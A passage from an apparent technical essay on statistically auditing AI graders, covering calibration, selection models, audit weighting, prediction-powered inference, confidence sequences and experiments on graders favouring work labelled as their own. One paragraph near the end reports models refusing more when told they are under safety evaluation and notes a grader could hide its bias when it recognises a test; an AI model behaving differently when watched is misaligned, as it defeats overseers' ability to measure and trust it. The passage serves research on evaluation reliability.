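A large difference in J between candidates is a warning sign, but estimates can be wrong even without one. On the maths questions, the difference was not statistically significant for either grader, yet the reused calibration turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other. On the law questions, Mistral Large's raw pass rates overstated both candidates' accuracy by 39 points. These errors happened to cancel, so the estimated lead was 2.5 points against a true 2.6. Fiedler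 recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each candidate, with intervals.

### When the human labels are wrong

Human reviewers also have a sensitivity and a specificity. If both are 0.95 and 90% of answers are right, reviewers will pass 86% of the answers (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Labelling more answers will make the team more confident in that figure but won't correct it.

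*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same formula can correct for the reviewers' errors. It needs estimates of their error rates, which could come from a smaller set of answers that experts have labeled more carefully. If each answer has only one label and the reviewers' reliability is unknown, the data do not determine the true rate.

Using human labels to measure a grader's error rates is even riskier, because people and graders may make the same mistakes. If both tend to pass long wrong answers, the grader will seem more accurate than it is, and the correction won't remove their shared preference for long answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues can correct for human error here only by assuming that people and graders err independently.

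On questions of taste or values, the truth may be only what suitable people think. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health, so the corrected figure estimates what the experts would have said. If the experts disagree, as the Thai bar examiners did, correcting towards their average can't show which of them is right.

Audit results also depend on how people read the items. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, in order to study pay. When the labels were compared with a field in which employers can mark a job as remote, the model appeared to flag some postings wrongly, but the field was usually at fault, since 86% of those postings were remote according to their text. A reader's decisions also tracked pay about three times as steeply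 when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, but it is still a good reason to hide the grader's verdict and the candidate's name from auditors.

### Selection models

In many logs, the answers that humans labeled were not chosen at random. Reviewers may have looked at answers that users complained about, or at whatever seemed odd. Similarly, a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them, and the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values for such situations. It obtains a single value only by assuming that the recorded facts account for the selection and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

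In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed modelling the selection itself. Applied to a log of graded answers, a selection model has two equations:

*tendency to get a review = effect of recorded features + u*

*human score = effect of recorded features + e*

Reviewers look at an answer if its tendency is above zero. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything that the log leaves out. If they are negatively correlated, reviewers tend to choose answers that are worse than the log suggests. The model assumes that *u* and *e* have a joint normal distribution. For answers with the same recorded features, this gives:

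*average score of reviewed answers = average score of all answers + c × λ*

The constant *c* reflects the correlation between *u* and *e*. The term λ depends only on the share of answers that reviewers look at. It is 0.29 when they look at 84% and 1.53 when they look at 16%.

Suppose reviewers grade 84% of answers on quiet days, with an average of 57.1, and 16% on busy days, with an average of 44.7. Solving the two equations for the two unknowns gives a *c* of −10 and an average of 60 for all answers, which is higher than the average for reviewed answers on either kind of day.

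This calculation requires a variable that affects which answers get reviewed but has no other connection with the scores, a condition called an exclusion restriction. Workload doesn't meet this condition if harder questions arrive on busy days or if tired reviewers mark more harshly. The estimate of 60 also depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, because it extrapolates to a day on which reviewers check every answer, and no such day occurred. Without a variable that meets the exclusion restriction, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The grader studies in this section use other methods, mostly random audits, so applying Heckman's model to a grader's log is only a proposal.

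### Weighting by the chance of an audit

A team that runs its own random audit doesn't have to model how items were selected, because it sets the selection probabilities itself. Suppose a system has graded 1,000 items, and a second grader disputes 200 of the verdicts. People check all 200 and find that the system was wrong on 80. If they stop there, the system's error rate could be anything from 8% to 88%, depending on how many of the 800 undisputed verdicts are wrong. So they also check a random 10% of those, or 80 items, and find 4 errors.

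The raw error rate among the audited items is 84 out of 280, or 30%. This is far too high because disputed items make up most of the audit but only a fifth of the log. The remedy is to divide each item by its chance of an audit. A disputed item had a chance of 1 and counts once, while an undisputed item had a chance of 0.1 and counts ten times:

*(80 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 1,000 = 12%*

This method is called inverse-probability weighting. It makes no assumption about why the graders disagreed or how accurate they are.

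All the uncertainty in the 12% comes from the undisputed items, where one more error would have added a whole point. The same 280 labels could have gone further:

| Audit plan | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| All 200 disputed items and 80 undisputed | ±3.6 points |
| 280 items at random from the whole log | ±3.2 points |
| 100 disputed items and 180 undisputed | ±2.6 points |

Checking every disputed item is useful for fixing those items, but here it is the worst of the three plans for estimating the error rate. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, found the same pattern in simulations with three graders, where choosing items by how much the graders disagreed did markedly worse than choosing them uniformly at random. The best rule makes an item's chance of being audited proportional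 to the remaining uncertainty about its human label, measured as the label's standard deviation given everything known about the item. Their method estimates this uncertainty from earlier audits, and it needed about 10% fewer human labels than uniform auditing.

### Using the grader's verdicts as well

An audit estimate based only on human labels ignores the grader's verdicts on all the other items. **Prediction-powered inference** uses both. For a uniform random audit, it is:

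*estimate = grader's pass rate on the unaudited items + average of (human label − grader's verdict) in the audit*

If the grader passes 55% of the unaudited answers, and passes 5 points more than people do on the audited ones, the estimate is 50%. The result is right on average however the grader's errors are distributed. A tuned version, PPI++, allows for how informative the grader is:

*estimate = human pass rate in the audit + λ × (grader's pass rate on the unaudited items − its pass rate in the audit)*

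This λ is unrelated to Heckman's. Setting it to 1 gives the first formula. The tuned version uses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. For an uninformative grader, that λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these estimators with the calibration formula. They assume that labels are missing completely at random, meaning that whether an item gets a label does not depend on the item. They prove that, with enough data, the tuned version is at least as precise as any standard alternative for pass/fail verdicts, and that the calibration formula is less precise than even the untuned version. The table uses their variance formulas for the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, when half the answers are right and the grader's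 verdicts are free and unlimited.

| Method | Human labels needed for equal precision |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 |
| Calibration formula | 1,020 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 590 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 505 |

The calibration formula doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed here, because it uses them only to measure the grader's error rates and not to estimate the pass rate directly.

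A weak grader saves few human labels, whichever method is used. Chen, Lu and colleagues tried the estimators on three sets of 414 to 494 human votes choosing between chatbot answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the graders, and the estimators used human labels for a random 10% of each set. The tuned version gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the calibration formula. But by a rough calculation, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The graders' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, apparently too low for their verdicts to help.

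Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested whether using an AI grader reduces the number of human labels an audit needs. Eight models graded one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of grader and candidate. The calibration formula needed fewer labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 84% of its verdicts about GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many labels as a random audit. The best pair, GPT-5.5 grading Llama 3.1 8B, would have needed about 31% fewer. These figures assume that the team can choose how many right and wrong answers to label, which it can't know in advance. They also apply only to the calibration formula, and prediction-powered methods might have saved more labels.

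A model's stated confidence can help plan an audit even when it is unreliable. Choi, Kuai and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and weighted the results. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Sampling the same number from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

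### Doubly robust estimates

When the chance of an audit varies between items, a researcher can combine predictions with weights. The estimate is the average, over all items, of:

*prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of audit*

The second term applies only to audited items. The predictions can come from any model that uses what is known about each item, such as its length, its topic and the graders' verdicts.

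Suppose a model predicts errors in 40% of the disputed items and 2% of the undisputed items in the log of 1,000, for a total of 96 errors. People found 80 errors among the disputed items, as predicted, so nothing changes there. Among the 80 audited undisputed items, they found 4 errors where the model predicted 1.6. Multiplying the difference by ten adds 24 errors, which makes 120, or 12% again. The audit corrected the estimate even though the model predicted far too few errors among the undisputed items. Predictions that distinguish between individual items would also make the estimate more precise.

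Statisticians call such an estimator "doubly robust" because, with enough data, it is right if either the predictions or the audit probabilities are right. In a planned audit the probabilities are known, so bad predictions only make the estimate less precise, as long as the prediction for an item never uses that item's own label. If the labels were collected without a plan, the probabilities have to be estimated too, so both they and the predictions can be wrong.

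### Agents whose errors depend on the path taken

Ameur and colleagues apply this estimator to agents, whose tasks can take many steps. A grader may miss successes more often in long runs than in short ones. Their paper cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. The grader's error rates will then differ between two agents that take different routes, even if the grader isn't told which agent it is grading.

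In a partly synthetic test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied the calibration formula using the grader's true average error rates. Its estimates were still off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With a random audit and the doubly robust estimator, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points.

An alternative is to measure the grader's error rates separately for each kind of run, but this needs many labels. With 48 kinds of run, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of the runs that mattered, and the typical error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the typical error was still 8 points. Auditing a random 12% of the runs reduced it to about 2 points.

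### Audits that can stop at any time

Teams often watch the results as labels come in and stop when the answer looks clear. This invalidates ordinary confidence intervals, which assume the results are checked only once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and checked the interval after each of 3,000 runs. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

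A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when the team stops auditing. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a possible value of the true rate, such as 60%, at odds that would be fair if 60% were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, so if the gambler reaches $20, the team rules out 60%. The team tests other possible values the same way, and those not ruled out form the interval. In the same simulation, the intervals built this way contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of the audits.

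Gao and colleagues combine such a sequence with their rule for choosing items. In one test, they estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human votes on chatbot answers, using three cheaper graders to guide the audit. Their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. Leaving the stopping point open increases the number of labels required. By a standard calculation, a random audit with its size fixed in advance would have needed only about 360 labels for a 95% interval of that width.

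The intervals remained valid in simulations where all three graders failed in the same way on 8% of the items. This guarantee comes from the random audit, and the graders affect only how many human labels the audit needs. It holds only while the items come from the same source, so the audit has to start again if the candidate or its users' questions change.

### Items that nobody audits

Sometimes people label only the answers that look good, so the log contains verdicts they have confirmed but none they have rejected. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, try to correct a grader from such data. They represent each comparison as a direction in a numerical space, from the losing answer to the winning one. They match a portion of the unlabelled comparisons to the confirmed ones and reverse the grader's verdict where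 the match is poor. They report that this improves agreement with human preferences.

Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the confirmed comparisons are typical of all those the grader gets right, and that the grader's mistakes point in clearly different directions. Selective labelling can violate the first assumption. For instance, if people never confirm verdicts in favour of very short answers, the method may reverse such verdicts even when they are right.

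Without assumptions of this kind, a method can work only if every kind of item has some chance of being audited. Weighting can't make up for a group with no chance of an audit, because the group has no audited items to weight. In one example from Ameur and colleagues, the available labels could not correct the grader on 20% of an agent's runs, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is outside that range. The true rate was 52.5%.

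An audit that covers only the items a model flagged can't find the ones it missed. In Farahat's job postings, the usual check would be to read a sample of those the model flagged as remote. The model would have passed, since it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings. But it missed 55% of the remote ones, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. As a result, remote jobs seemed to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs, but the corrected figure was about 15%. Similarly, checking only the answers that a grader fails would never reveal the bad answers that it passes.

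A tiny chance of being audited satisfies the condition but makes the estimate fragile. In the largest group of unflagged postings, one audited posting could stand for 300 others, so a single misreading would count 300 times.

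## Experiments that change one feature of the answer

A random audit measures how often a grader is wrong, but it doesn't show what influences the grader's verdicts. Suppose a grader passes long answers more often than short ones. It may be biased toward length or toward the candidate that wrote the long answers, or the long answers may be better. If length, quality and authorship vary together, more verdicts of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

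An experiment can settle it by holding the answer fixed and changing one feature. When the same grader marks two versions of an answer, the quality of the answer and the grader's severity are the same both times, so they cancel:

*difference in scores = effect of the changed feature + difference in noise*

Repeating the experiment enough times averages out the noise in the grades. The difference in grades measures bias only if the change doesn't affect the answer's quality. Changing the author's name doesn't affect it, but adding three paragraphs might.

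Such experiments are hard to run with human judges. Posner and Saran note in *Judge AI* (2026) that judges rarely agree to take part in studies, so researchers often use students instead. Unlike graders, judges also remember earlier versions of a case. Graders' verdicts are cheap. Sunkavalli made 110,571 calls to language models for the essay audit, while the experiment that Posner and Saran borrowed had 31 judges.

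Because AI graders can easily score the same answer many times, researchers can also check whether an effect is larger than a grader's ordinary inconsistency. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) compared the score differences linked to identity cues with the variation between a grader's repeated scores. The differences clearly exceeded this variation for three of the five models whose work was graded, but could have been noise for the other two, Claude and Codex.

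### Telling a grader who the author is

Self-preference is hard to isolate because models' answers differ in style and quality as well as authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in style by using a task with no writing. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model choose 20 for a story. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

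The same ten models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for each grader's severity and the quality of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues found that graders gave their own selections an average of 0.18 extra points. This average fell to 0.00 when Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were excluded.

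Those two graders barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. A grader that gives everything about the same score can seem to favour itself even if it treats its own selections no differently. If other graders score its selections low, it will score them higher than the adjustment predicts. This probably explains the 0.18, since Llama gave its own selections an average of 5.51 and the others 5.47.

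For the main experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each grader's own selections with other models' selections of similar quality. Two selections counted as similar if the grader's own blind scores for them were within 0.25 points overall and within 1 point on every criterion. This gave 40 pairs per grader. The grader then saw each selection by itself, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes "another language model". Half the labels were false, so the displayed source and the actual source varied separately. The table shows the average scores.

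| Actual source | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

In the regression, answers scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the other label. The actual source had an effect of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The label had the same effect whether the claim of authorship was true or false.

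The estimate for the label is more informative than the estimate for the actual source, because it compares each selection with itself. The source estimate is close to zero largely by design, and Chae and colleagues use it to check their matching. Suppose a grader has a hidden self-preference and gives its own selections an extra half point. The matching will pair them with selections that are half a point better, so the comparison won't show the favouritism. The evidence against hidden self-preference therefore comes from the blind scores.

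Stories labelled as the grader's own work scored higher on all four criteria than stories labelled as another model's. The gap was 0.57 points for how closely the story's elements depended on one another, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling and 0.29 for coherence. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label, by between 0.19 and 0.65 points. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label added 0.15 points on average and the other label subtracted 0.28, so most of the gap was a penalty for work labelled as another model's. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for work labelled as their own but did not reliably lower them for work labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for the latter but did not reliably raise them for the former.

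Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the grader's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, a much smaller share of the range than in the story task. The label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12.

This bias matters only if the grader is told who wrote the answer. Many systems don't reveal this, but a system in which a model revises and rescores its own drafts may reveal both the author and earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran 192,000 evaluations and found that showing the grader a previous score alongside an answer pulled the new score towards it. One control condition described the answer as a revision but gave no score, which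 helps separate the effect of the score from the effect of knowing that the answer is a revision.

### When the scale runs out

A label can have the same effect on every answer and still look like favouritism, because rating scales have a minimum and a maximum. Suppose a grader marks out of 10, and naming an expert as the author adds one point to the mark it would otherwise give.

| Candidate | Score without the label | Score with the label | Gain |
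|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Weaker | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The label seems to help the weaker candidate half a point more than the strong one, but only because the scale stops at 10. The same thing happens when the grader gives whole numbers. If half of the strong candidate's answers get 9 and half get 10, the extra point raises the 9s but not the 10s, so the average again goes from 9.5 to 10.

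The top of the scale can also hide real favouritism. Suppose the label would add two points to the strong candidate's score and half a point to the weaker one's, but the strong candidate is already within half a point of the maximum. Both scores would then rise by half a point.

Subtracting one gain from another is called "difference-in-differences", a common method in economics and political science. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that almost all versions of the method assume that effects add up, an assumption that is inappropriate for ordered ratings.

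In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), five models rated the moral character of a woman in a short story on a nine-point scale. In earlier research, people rated a victim of sexual assault about 0.9 points lower if she had first consented to some intimacy. Liu reports that none of the models did this. But only two models, both versions of ChatGPT, gave usable ratings for the story with and without the earlier consent. Each averaged the maximum of 9.0 in both cases, so the scale may have hidden a difference. One of them also gave 9.0 to a woman who had not been assaulted, so its ratings could not have shown any extra sympathy for victims.

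The author-label experiment may have the same problem to a lesser degree. The three graders with the highest blind scores (Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5) also raised their scores least under the "own" label. However, GPT-5.5 averaged only about 5 out of 7, and Llama's scores fell under both labels, so lack of room for higher scores can't be the whole explanation.

One remedy is to repeat the experiment on a scale with a wider range. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which used ratings from −50 to 50, suggests trying a wider or unlimited scale, and also one whose ends are tied to fixed examples. But a new scale may itself change how a grader scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which compares scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points, recommends checking results on several scales.

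Another remedy is to use a statistical model that allows for the limits. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend logit models for some outcomes of this kind. As with differences in severity, the same proportional change in the odds moves a pass rate near 50% much more than one near 100%, so gains that differ in percentage points may be equal as proportional changes in the odds. Choosing between these two measures requires an assumption that the scores alone can't test. If nearly every answer gets the top score, no model can recover the missing information.

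Researchers can also report how the label changes the probability of each score, as Hole and Ratcliffe (2025) do in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*. In the example above, this would show the 9s turning into 10s. The most convincing evidence of favouritism is a label that raises one candidate's scores and lowers another's, because the end of a scale can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss.

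The same caution applies to studies of real records that compare two gains. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined scientific papers that had received both human reviews and reviews written with a language model's help. The assisted reviews gave higher ratings than the human ones, by 0.34 points for papers also written with such help and by 0.24 points for other papers. The difference of 0.10 is weak evidence of favouritism (*p* = 0.058). It could also arise if the assisted papers were weaker on average, either because weaker papers had more room to gain or because assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of any kind.

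The choice between rating and ranking can also affect the conclusion. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested a published finding that language models favored a demographic group when rating applications but penalized it when ranking them. The researchers fixed their main tests in advance and did not find the reversal. The advantage in ratings was 0.047 points, about half the published figure, and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The estimated difference between formats was too imprecise to rule out a reversal by itself, but in further hiring tests the estimated effect on rankings was close to zero.

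### A language model in an experiment for judges

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had designed for US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. It also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, having expressed regret and worked for reconciliation, or unsympathetic, having publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

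Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times. The table shows their linear regression estimates of how each change affected the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, in percentage points. It also includes results from law students who had done the same experiment.

| Change in the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports reversing instead of upholding | +15 | −32 | −22 |
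| Defendant is unsympathetic instead of sympathetic | +35 | +1 | −6 |

Precedent affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, while the judges responded to the defendant's character. The judges also appeared to move away from precedent, but this effect was not statistically significant. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that case, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges.

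None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a researcher who had only read those reasons would have missed its influence. This is the main argument for changing one feature at a time. Posner and Saran also tried instructing GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, without success. When they told it to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared.

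The sample of human judges is small, with an average of fewer than eight per combination. The judges had an hour and access to the full documents, while GPT-4o read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the originals were too long. GPT-4o's 100 decisions measure how consistent that one model is, not how much models vary. Posner and Saran report that tests of other language models largely confirmed the result.

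Lawyers disagree about what makes a good decision on an appeal. Formalists think judges should follow precedent, while realists accept departures for moral or practical reasons, so GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy could be a strength or a weakness. Grading is different because a grader usually has stated criteria, and if those criteria concern only the text, ignoring an author label is plainly a strength. The appeal also had no candidate whose work GPT-4o might favour, so the experiment provides no evidence about self-preference. It does show that researchers can give judges and language models nearly the same test.

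### What the experiments miss

A change that seems to alter one feature may alter several. In the appeal, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the judges could have been reacting to nationality, remorse or the work for reconciliation. Separating these effects would require testing more versions of the case, which is easy with AI graders but hard with judges.

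Graders may also react to any change in the text, whatever its content, and a placebo can test for this. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted single words into test items for five language models. Adding "Black" changed the outcome measure by 0.102 on average and adding "White" changed it by 0.025, while the neutral word "standing" changed it by only −0.008. Adding a word was therefore not enough to produce the larger shift. An experiment on author labels could similarly include a label unrelated to authorship, such as a file number.

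A model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), telling four models that they were in a formal safety evaluation raised the rate at which they refused harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points. Those models were answering requests rather than grading, but a grader could react similarly. The comparison between versions would still be valid if recognising the test shifted all the grader's scores equally, but the experiment would underestimate the bias if it led the grader to suppress a preference. Showing the grader one version at a time, as Chae and colleagues did, makes it harder for the grader to notice the comparison.

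An experiment can't detect a reaction to a feature that nobody thought to vary, and graders can react to features that few people would expect to matter, such as the numbering of a marking scheme. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers without changing the descriptions, had graders mark again and converted the scores back to the original scale. It compared the resulting disagreement with that between two identical runs and found that no grader was fully immune to the change. To find other features worth testing, researchers can read the answers on which graders disagree most in a crossed grid. A random audit can also show that a grader makes errors that the known biases don't explain.

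Experiments measure how strongly a grader reacts to a feature but not how often the feature occurs in ordinary use. A large reaction to a rare label may matter less than a small reaction to length, which varies in almost every set of answers.

The results can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the experiment three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in total. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, although its provider still offered it under the same identifier. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.
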